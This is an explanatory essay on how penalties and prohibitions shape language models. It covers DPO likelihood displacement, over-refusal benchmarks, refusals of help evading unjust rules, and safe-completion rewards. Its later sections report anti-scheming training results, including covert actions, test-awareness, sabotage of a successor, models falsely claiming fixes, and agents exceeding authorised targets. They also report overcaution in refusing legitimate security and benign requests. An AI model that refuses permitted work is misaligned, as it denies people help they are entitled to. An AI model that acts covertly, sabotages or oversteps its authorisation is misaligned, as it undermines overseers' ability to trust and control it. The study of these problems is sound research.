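Suppose the model has only four possible replies to the dizzy user: a flat diagnosis (probability 0.50), a diagnosis with a caveat that only a doctor can confirm it (0.30), general facts and a referral (0.15), and a refusal (0.05). The developer penalises the flat diagnosis and hopes the model will give general facts and a referral instead.

With η = 1, the logits change by −0.50, +0.30, +0.15 and +0.05. Multiplying each old probability by e raised to its change gives 0.303, 0.405, 0.174 and 0.053. These add up to 0.935, and dividing by that total gives the new probabilities, about 0.32, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.06. Repeating the penalty continues the trend:

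| Penalty steps | Flat diagnosis | Hedged diagnosis | General facts | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

After four steps the flat diagnosis has almost disappeared, but general facts are also rarer than before training. The hedged diagnosis gains most because it was already the most likely alternative, and the update does not depend on which reply the developer wanted.

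This is more lopsided than the 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 that would result from deleting the flat diagnosis and keeping the other replies in proportion. Each step multiplies the probability ratio between two unpenalised outputs by e^(η(p_i − p_j)), which always shifts it towards the likelier one. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves a general version for a single step: a stronger penalty never spreads probability more evenly among the alternatives, and it leaves their proportions unchanged only if they were all equally likely. When several alternatives are about equally likely and the rest are negligible, the likely ones share most of the gain, according to *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026).

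Penalising a reply the model hardly ever gives mostly shifts probability among the other replies. Suppose the flat diagnosis is already down to 0.01, with the hedged diagnosis at 0.59, general facts at 0.30 and refusals at 0.10. One more step takes less than one percentage point from the flat diagnosis but adds about eight to the hedged one. Most of that gain comes from general facts, which fall to 0.26, and refusals, which fall to 0.07. The step lowers the penalised logit by η(1 − p_k), so the push is strongest when the penalised reply's probability is close to zero.

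An older method had a partial safeguard against this. Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop models from repeating themselves. For each position in a training text, *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) writes the quantity to minimise as

loss = −log p(y) − α Σ_c log(1 − p(c))

where y is the correct next token, α sets the strength of the penalty, and c runs over the penalised tokens. In the basic version, these are the tokens already used in the text, apart from y. With one penalised token, the second term pushes its logit down in proportion to p(c) instead of 1 − p(c). At a probability of 0.50 the two penalties are equally strong, but at 0.01 this one is 99 times weaker, so it fades as it succeeds. The first term also tells the model which token should come instead.

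Welleck and colleagues found that their method substantially reduced repetition, and human judges preferred the resulting text to that from ordinary training. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) later criticised the token-by-token version because it can make irrelevant tokens more likely. This happens because, with a softmax, even this gentler penalty raises every unpenalised logit in proportion to the token's current probability, whether or not the token makes sense.

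### Penalising a reply also moves similar ones

The arithmetic so far treats each logit as a number that training can adjust separately. In a real network, training adjusts the parameters, and the same parameters produce every logit. Lowering the logit of one output therefore also changes the logits of others, especially those that the network represents similarly.

The flat and hedged diagnoses are probably similar in this sense. Suppose any push on one carries over to the other at 80% strength. The flat diagnosis then moves by −0.50 + 0.8 × 0.30 = −0.26, and the hedged one by 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.50 = −0.10. General facts and refusals still move by +0.15 and +0.05. After one step, the probabilities are about 0.44 for the flat diagnosis, 0.31 for the hedged one, 0.20 for general facts and 0.06 for refusals. The penalty reduces the flat diagnosis more slowly, but this time general facts gain most.

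Sharing helps here because the reply that resembles the forbidden one is also unwanted. It does harm when the developer wants to keep the similar reply. It can also affect replies to other prompts, as when refusals spread to harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) analyses this spread with the same kind of mathematics.

### When the preferred answer loses too

Developers often pair a penalty with an example of what they want. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), each training example is a prompt with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. Training minimises

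loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ) ] )

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives to reply y, and π_ref(y) is the probability from a fixed reference model, usually a copy from just before this stage. β is a positive setting that controls how close the model stays to the reference, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss falls as the part in square brackets grows, which happens whenever the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected reply's probability rises.

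This training includes a preferred reply but doesn't guarantee that it will replace the rejected one. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, the loss controls only the margin between the two replies. It doesn't fix the probability of either, or determine where the remaining probability goes. Suppose both replies start at 0.10. If training doubles the preferred reply to 0.20 and leaves the rejected one unchanged, the bracket is log 2, or about 0.7. If it halves the preferred reply to 0.05 and cuts the rejected one to 0.001, the bracket is log 0.5 − log 0.01, or about 3.9. The second result has the lower loss, although the preferred reply is now less likely and about 15 percentage points of probability have moved to replies that the developer never mentioned.

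Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this fall in the preferred reply's probability "likelihood displacement" and reproduced it in a very simple setting. They asked three small models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. After briefly fine-tuning the models on the preferred word, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows some of their results, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. The fourth column gives the preferred word's probability before and after its largest drop during training.

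| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | forms of "yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

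Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when it reverses the answer, for example by moving probability from "No" to "Yes". A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless. The catastrophic cases occurred when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings.

A model has a vector for every token and computes the token's logit as the dot product of that vector and the model's internal state. DPO pushes the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

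Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for mildness. "Yes" is (2, 1), "No" is (−2, 1) and "Never" is (−3, −1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 2). Moving the internal state by this difference changes the logit of "Yes" by 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, that of "No" by 0, and that of "Never" by −5. "No" also gets a direct boost as the preferred answer, but if that boost is less than 4, the logit of "Yes" rises more than that of "No". This happens because "Never" is a stronger negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" means moving towards agreement.

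Razin and colleagues then found the same thing in safety training. They wanted Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two replies from the model and marked a refusal as better than a reply that complied. If both replies refused or both complied, another model chose the better one. Because the models already refused most of these requests, both replies were refusals for more than 70% of them, and DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal over another.

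The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on prompts that Razin and colleagues had held out of training. The only aim of this training was to make the models refuse, whereas safety training often trades some refusals for helpfulness. The developer intended something like "don't refuse so clumsily", but the models learned to help with unsafe requests.

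Removing pairs of similar replies from the training data can prevent the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues scored how similar the two replies in a pair are in the model's internal states. In separate tests on two general datasets, this score predicted how much less likely the preferred replies would become, while a count of the textual edits between the two replies did not. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant replies both tended to score high, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the rates fell again. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

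### Where does the probability go?

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains displacement differently, starting from the softmax. In DPO, the rejected replies often come from a fixed dataset, and the model being trained might never write them. Penalising them is like penalising the flat diagnosis when its probability was 0.01. The penalty moves probability from nearly every output to the most likely one, which Ren and Sutherland call the "squeezing effect".

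Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes an experiment that measured how DPO changed the probability of different texts after ten rounds of ordinary fine-tuning. DPO made the preferred replies less likely, along with the rejected ones and even unrelated sentences that had never appeared in training. Their probabilities all fell faster than under further fine-tuning at the same learning rate. Probability rose for the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at every position, which doesn't need to be a sensible or even grammatical reply. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat simple phrases after such training.

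Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't explain their one-word results. The earlier softmax arithmetic shows why if we add a reward for the preferred word that is as strong as the penalty on the rejected one. The penalty raises every logit i by η p_i, and the reward lowers it by the same amount. These terms cancel, leaving +η for the preferred word and −η for the rejected one, so the preferred word's probability can only rise. Displacement with one-word answers therefore also requires a change in the model's internal state.

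In a thesis, Ren accepts the calculation but argues that the cancellation is exact only for the first token. After that, the two replies contain different text, so the model predicts their next tokens from different contexts, and the leftover squeezing can accumulate. To check this, Ren trained a toy model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens on random sequences. Rewards alone made its predictions more even, whereas combining rewards with equally strong penalties concentrated them on a few tokens.

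Both explanations are probably right about different cases. Razin and colleagues explain why "Yes" can become more likely than "No", and Ren and Sutherland explain why long DPO training shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, even in unrelated text. The fall in refusals fits either explanation. Compliance differed from both refusals, and it was already fairly likely, since Llama complied with about a quarter of the unsafe prompts before DPO.

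*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) gives an equation that makes the role of similarity precise. Let s⁺ be the gradient of the preferred reply's log-probability, meaning the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest, and let s⁻ be the same for the rejected reply. Then

rate of change of log π(y⁺) = d⁺ ‖s⁺‖² − d⁻ ⟨s⁺, s⁻⟩

where d⁺ and d⁻ are the strengths of the reward and the penalty, ‖s⁺‖ is the length of s⁺, and ⟨s⁺, s⁻⟩ measures the overlap between the two directions. In DPO the strengths are equal, so the preferred reply loses probability whenever the overlap is greater than ‖s⁺‖². If s⁺ has length 1, s⁻ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the overlap is 1.2 and the preferred reply loses. At a cosine of 0.4 the overlap is 0.8 and it gains. This covers the effect of a single pair on itself. Ren attributes much of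 the loss to the combined effect of all the other pairs in the dataset.

Researchers are still working on displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected replies towards zero, and proposes changes to the loss. But some reports of displacement don't show that the preferred reply became less likely overall. *ACPO* (2026), which trained models that process images and text, tracked a "reward" for each reply that normally measures how much likelier the reply has become since training began. Under standard DPO, the preferred reply's reward first rose and then dropped to about +2, while the rejected reply's fell to −25. If the reward has its usual meaning, the preferred reply lost some of its earlier gain but was still likelier than before training. In *Stable Preference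 Optimization* (2025), the preferred replies also gained probability, as did the outputs that had been likeliest before DPO.

### Learning only from wrong answers

Penalties can work well without any example of what to do instead. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 maths problems by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program scored every answer +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Zhu and colleagues used only the correct answers in one version of the training and only the wrong ones in another, and compared both versions with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that use correct and wrong answers together.

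The table shows the percentage of problems in two test sets that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
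| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

On MATH, a model that had only been penalised did nearly as well on its first attempt as models that had also been rewarded. Its answers also stayed varied, so it could still solve as many problems in 256 attempts as before training. Rewarding only correct answers made the model repeat solutions it had already found and lose some others. The AIME results are less certain because AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 46.7% is only two problems.

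This is consistent with the squeezing effect because the wrong answers came from the model itself, so the penalties mostly fell on likely outputs. In the worked example, the first penalty step reduced the largest of the four probabilities from 0.50 to 0.43. The other three became less even among themselves, but the distribution as a whole became more even. The penalties also end once the model stops giving a wrong answer, whereas training on a fixed dataset of rejected replies can keep penalising replies the model no longer gives.

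The scoring matters at least as much. The program penalised every wrong answer, so if penalising one mistake made another more likely, the model would soon make that mistake and be penalised for it too. As long as the model must give an answer, the prohibition "do not answer this problem incorrectly" leaves the same options as "answer this problem correctly". By contrast, "do not give a flat diagnosis" still allows a hedged one, and a developer who penalises only flat diagnoses will never correct it.

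The model also has to be able to find the right answer. A penalty raises the logit of each alternative in proportion to its current probability, so an answer with a probability of one in a million hardly moves. Zhu and colleagues' model could already solve 96.9% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts. They trained their other model, Qwen3-4B, with its long reasoning mode switched off. Penalties alone raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the original model achieved with reasoning switched on. They conclude that penalties refine what a model already knows and don't teach it new behaviour.

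These results suggest a condition for when penalties alone are enough. After excluding everything that the penalties cover, most of the remaining probability must be on replies the developer wants, and those replies must not be too similar to the penalised ones in the model's internal states. The first part is the ratio

P(wanted) / (1 − P(penalised))

For the dizzy user, if training penalises only the flat diagnosis, the hedged diagnosis becomes the most common reply, and general facts make up 0.15/0.50, or 30%, of the replies that remain. General facts become the most common reply, at 0.15/0.20, or 75%, if training penalises both diagnoses. A developer can estimate what will replace the penalised replies before training by sampling replies from the model, discarding those the penalty covers, and reading the rest. If most of the rest are bad, the developer needs to penalise more kinds of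 reply or supply examples of good ones.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the much broader claim that prohibitions are structurally better than positive preferences for training models. It argues that errors are discrete and can be listed, whereas good replies vary continuously with context. This doesn't fit the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which the paper cites as support, because a maths problem usually has one correct answer and endless wrong ones. The paper also says that as training eliminates bad replies, probability concentrates on correct ones. That is true if the model started with suitable habits, but the model in the dizzy-user example didn't have them.

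Even in mathematics, Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined after hundreds of training steps with penalties alone. Adding the rewards for correct answers back at a tenth of their normal weight prevented the decline, and gave the best or nearly the best score at almost every number of attempts allowed per problem. They tested only Qwen models, which are unusually good at mathematics for their size, so a model that starts out weaker at mathematics might gain less.

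Penalties can also fall on the correct parts of a wrong answer. In an example from Ren's thesis, a model has to count the odd primes below 30. It correctly lists all the primes below 30, but then leaves 29 out of its list of the odd ones and counts 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of this answer equally, including the correct first list, which also appears in correct answers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) calls the result "lazy likelihood displacement", meaning that the probability of correct answers rises very little or even falls.

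Ren's thesis reports that removing the penalty from the tokens most likely to cause this harm raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five maths tests from 41.1% to 41.9%. Removing all the penalties lowered it to 39.8%. These differences are small, but they suggest that the penalties helped overall and that some of them lowered the score.

It may therefore be hard to choose the best wrong answers to learn from. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds that penalising a wrong answer does more harm to correct answers when the model was already unlikely to give that wrong answer, and when it resembles a correct one. The first condition applies to random mistakes, and the second often applies to near misses. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) nonetheless favours near misses, citing evidence that they teach a model much more than random errors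 do, and trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. For a ban on diagnosis, the equivalent would be to penalise hedged diagnoses, which are close to the general facts the developer wants to keep.

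## How far does a trained prohibition reach beyond its examples?

A developer who trains a model not to give medical advice can show it only some of the requests it will meet. The model learns from those examples which requests to refuse, and it can draw the line in the wrong place. It might refuse to say how much water to drink on a hot day, or it might still diagnose a user whose message doesn't look like any of the examples. The same model can be too strict about one topic and too lax about another.

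### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

A test of over-refusal needs both safe and unsafe prompts, because a model could get a perfect score on safe prompts alone by refusing nothing, or on unsafe prompts alone by refusing everything. *XSTest* (2023), an early benchmark by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe. *XSTest* also has 200 unsafe prompts that share their templates, as *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes, so a model can't do well by reacting to the template. Several leading models of 2023 over-refused substantially. One version of Llama 2 dismissed questions about how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack as "not meaningful". *XSTest*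 attributes the over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models were too sensitive to particular words. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, added a benchmark of longer conversations. They used simple measures, such as telling the model to ignore the word that triggered the refusal, to get four Llama models to answer more safe prompts.

Frontier models now rarely refuse benign requests in their developers' own tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* cites Anthropic's 2025 figures, in which Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, Opus 4.1 refused 0.13% and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But these averages depend on how close the test prompts come to what is prohibited, and Opus 4.5's refusals were concentrated in a few areas,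 including chemical weapons and cybersecurity.

Over-refusal can be common in security work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 requests students made while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in an American competition. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making a system harder to attack and zero for requests about reading logs.

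The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statement from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the difference probably did not arise only because students tended to mention authorisation when asking for something sensitive. They suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers who lie. The models refused 50% of requests with both a sensitive word and a claim of authorisation, but this is weak evidence because the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

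Individual words explain few of these refusals. By the same arithmetic, only about 120 of the requests contained a listed word, and those requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. A classifier given a numerical representation of each request's meaning predicted refusals much better than one given the listed words and claims of authorisation. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones, including ordinary security work.

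Developers can also widen a prohibition on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. In September 2026, Anthropic accepted that the classifiers screening the use of Claude Fable 5.1, which are separate programs from the model, would block some benign requests in exchange for a wider safety margin. The same trade-off also appears when developers haven't chosen it. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones.

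### Why the boundary falls too wide

A harmful training example contains a lot of harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help creating a fake testimonial video. A model trained to refuse this request may learn to associate refusal with "Can you help me" and "create a video" as well as with the fraud.

To test this, they took harmful requests from the training data and removed only the harm. A request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They then reworded these harmless requests in three stages, until little was left but the general topic, such as how to obtain documents safely from an office. The table shows the percentage of these requests that a version of Llama 3 without its usual refusals declined before and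 after training.

| Harmless request | Before training | After training on refusals only | After training on refusals and ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training request with the harm removed | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| Some details dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Only the general topic left | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

In the last column, the model refuses less often as requests move away from the training example, but it still refuses nearly half of the most distant ones. When the training data contains only refusals, the prohibition has hardly any boundary, because refusing everything fits the data perfectly.

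The choice of harmless training examples matters more than their number. Xue and colleagues compared two sets, one of about 22,000 ordinary requests and one of 248 harmless requests adapted from the harmful ones. The model refused 96% of school maths problems after training with the first set and only 1% after training with the second. On a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, its refusal rate fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, still far above the 16.8% before any of this training. With the second set, however, the model also complied with more of the harmful requests in one test (8.0%, compared with 1.4%). These experiments exaggerate the problem, since nobody would release a model that refuses 96% of maths problems, but they show the mechanism clearly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) supports the remedy of training on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. It used matched pairs in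 which one prompt asks for a factual explanation of an event and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. Training on pairs near the boundary between acceptable and prohibited requests sharply reduced false refusals there.

The extent of a prohibition also depends on what the model learns to write when it refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. They always used the same requests, but varied the reply. Some replies began with a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", some only explained what was wrong with the request, and others combined the two. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

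| Reply in the training examples | Safe *XSTest* prompts answered | Harmful requests answered in two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% and 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Explanation that names the forbidden act | 80% | 4% and 5% |

Every version of the model was trained on the same forbidden requests, yet the last version answered twice as many safe prompts as the first. Kim and Kim argue that training on a stock refusal makes the model more likely to rely on superficial features of the request. This is plausible, because "I can't help with that" fits any request, whereas "counterfeiting money is illegal" makes no sense as a reply to a question about balloons. The model therefore has to use the content of the request to write the explanation. Compliance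 with harmful requests also rose slightly in both tests. Kim and Kim used base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the effect may be smaller in a model that has already learned to refuse.

### Refusing to help people break bad rules

The benchmarks above count a refusal as a mistake if the request is harmless. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied requests for help breaking rules that don't deserve to be obeyed. They use "blind refusal" to mean a model's tendency to decline such requests regardless of whether the rule is defensible.

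They divided their cases into five families. Four of these give a reason for breaking the rule:

- The authority has no right to make the rule, as with a curfew imposed by a military junta.
- The content of the rule is unjust, absurd or obsolete, as with a workplace that bans red clothing for no reason.
- The authority applies the rule unfairly, for example by fining one street vendor and ignoring dozens of others.
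- The circumstances justify an exception, for example when a member of staff uses an emergency exit during a fire drill because the accessible route is blocked for a wheelchair user.

The fifth family is a control group of fair, properly applied rules, which a model should refuse to help anyone evade. Pattison and colleagues combined the families with 19 types of authority, including national governments, armies, landlords, families and clubs, and left out combinations that made no sense. A language model wrote the 1,290 requests, and automated checks rejected cases in which the injustice was debatable. The researchers gave the requests to 18 configurations from seven model families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. Some configurations differed only in whether reasoning was switched on.

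When there was a good reason to break the rule, the models refused 75.4% of the time. They helped most often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%) and least often when the circumstances justified an exception (22.7%). The rate of help for unjust and absurd rules was between these two, so the models refused at least two thirds of those requests as well. They helped with 4.2% of the control cases.

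Some refusals had another justification, since 57.4% of the requests called for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to make weapons or commit fraud. The models still refused 59.6% of the remaining requests. However, they helped with the other 40% or so, compared with only about 7% of the comparable control requests, so they distinguish good rules from bad ones to some extent.

"Refusal" here includes replies that offer sympathy, general information or a legal way to challenge the rule, as long as the user still can't do what they asked. A tenant who wants to get around a discriminatory housing policy and receives detailed advice about making a complaint counts as refused. Some developers would want this reply, especially as the model has only the tenant's account. The 75.4% figure is therefore a good measure of how often models decline to help people evade bad rules, but it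 probably overstates how often declining is a mistake.

The models often discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, then refused anyway. The language model that classified the replies found such a discussion in 56.5% of refusals, though human reviewers found it less often. Reasoning before answering made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, which helped with 9.7% of the justified requests when it reasoned and 9.9% when it didn't. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but also with 33.5% of the control cases, so it was more permissive without being much better at telling the two apart. Pattison and colleagues thought Gemini and Claude did best, although no model both helped often in the justified cases and rarely helped in the control cases.

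This looks like the problem of Wittgenstein's pupil, whose examples fit more than one rule. In most examples of harmful requests, the user wants to do something that is both harmful and against the rules. "Do not help people cause harm" and "do not help people break rules" fit such examples equally well, and they require different responses only when the rule being broken is bad.

### Training against covert actions

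A prohibition can also miss cases it should cover. Models sometimes comply with a forbidden request when a user rewords it, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Training on refusals can even reduce refusals elsewhere. *PsychoSafe* fine-tuned a model to refuse in a more psychologically informed way. The resulting model rarely refused safe requests, but it refused only 17% of the unsafe prompts in *XSTest*, compared with 59% for the original model. It had apparently learned to refuse the kinds of request in its training examples and to treat others as out of scope.

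OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to train a prohibition that reaches much further. They were worried about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. As a stand-in for scheming, they used covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

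The researchers wrote a set of principles, of which OpenAI published an abridged version. The central one is a prohibition on covert actions and strategic deception, whether direct or indirect. Most of the others address what a bare prohibition would leave open:

- On what to do instead, the model should share its reasoning and intentions with humans, report violations, and refuse and escalate the problem if it can't satisfy the principles.
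- On which new cases count, the model should assume that a doubtful action is a violation, and be just as strict in unfamiliar situations.
- On why deception is forbidden, the model should treat any pressure to deceive as contrary to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. It may not excuse a violation by appealing to the greater good.

In Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the researchers used deliberative alignment to teach these principles to two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. This method trains a model to recall and apply a written policy in its reasoning before it acts. The training situations covered only one type of covert action, secretly breaking rules, while the 26 evaluations also covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and cheating on the scoring of a task. Different researchers had built the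 evaluations independently, with different methods, so they were a harder test than evaluations that resemble the training scenarios.

| Measure | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer in both models, which is impressive for training on a single type of covert action. But the study can't show how much of the transfer came from the prohibition and how much from the instructions about reporting, doubtful cases and reasons, because the models learned them all together.

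The remaining failures were rare but sometimes serious. Sometimes the model never considered the principles, and sometimes it considered them but acted covertly anyway. Very occasionally, it invented new principles or badly misrepresented the real ones. The improvement was also much smaller in conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two reductions aren't directly comparable because it measured this one differently, and says it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller.

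Covert actions may also have fallen because the models recognised that they were being tested. When the researchers edited o3's reasoning to remove thoughts about being tested, covert actions increased, and when they added such thoughts, covert actions decreased. But explicit recognition can't directly account for most of the improvement, since it rose by 2.2 percentage points in o3 while covert actions fell by 12.6 points. It is harder to rule out that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. This problem is likely to get worse, since mentions of testing rose from 2.0% to 20.6% during a separate round of OpenAI's training that was meant only to improve a model's capabilities.

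Apollo Research also describes a test of whether the prohibition could override a goal a model already had. The researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor. The effects of this harmful training also spread beyond its examples, making covert actions more common even when they had nothing to do with the successor. Training on the principles then largely suppressed the sabotage, but when the researchers searched hard, they still found cases in which the model pursued it.

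The prohibition weakened slightly after more training on skills such as coding. o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the model began to treat the principles a little more like suggestions. In his talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn adds that the test scenarios were short, perhaps five to ten steps, and that both models had already been through a lot of alignment training. The new training may therefore have strengthened habits the models already had, and it might transfer less well to a model without them.

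OpenAI has reported an even larger improvement since then. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's true failure rate could still be above zero. A model with no failures in 100 attempts, for example, could have a true failure rate of about 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

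### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable, and then to comply or refuse. In 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, which trains the model to focus on what it can safely write in response. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5.

During fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between three kinds of reply. It answers a harmless request fully. If a topic is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general information without practical instructions. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. OpenAI changed its written policy to match. The old policy on illegal activity ruled out any request that sought advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled one that did. Under the new policy, the model considers whether its reply would make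 harm materially easier. It may give a broad overview of car thieves' methods, for instance, but should still refuse anyone who clearly intends harm.

In the reinforcement learning stage, one grader scores the safety of the reply, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A reply can count as helpful either because it does what the user asked or because it offers useful alternatives and a clear explanation. The following invented scores show how this works for a question about car theft:

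| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Broad overview of common methods | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A reward that only checks whether the model correctly refused would score the flat refusal and the refusal with advice equally, so the model would choose between them by existing habit. The product of the helpfulness and safety scores ranks all the compliant alternatives, so training on it teaches the model what to do instead. But an overview with slightly too much detail might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, and its reward of 0.9 would beat the safe overview's.

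OpenAI compared the methods in two ways. It trained a pair of models that differed only in the safety method, and it compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which differs from o3 in many other respects too. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Model | Replies rated safe | Reply judged more helpful |
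|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

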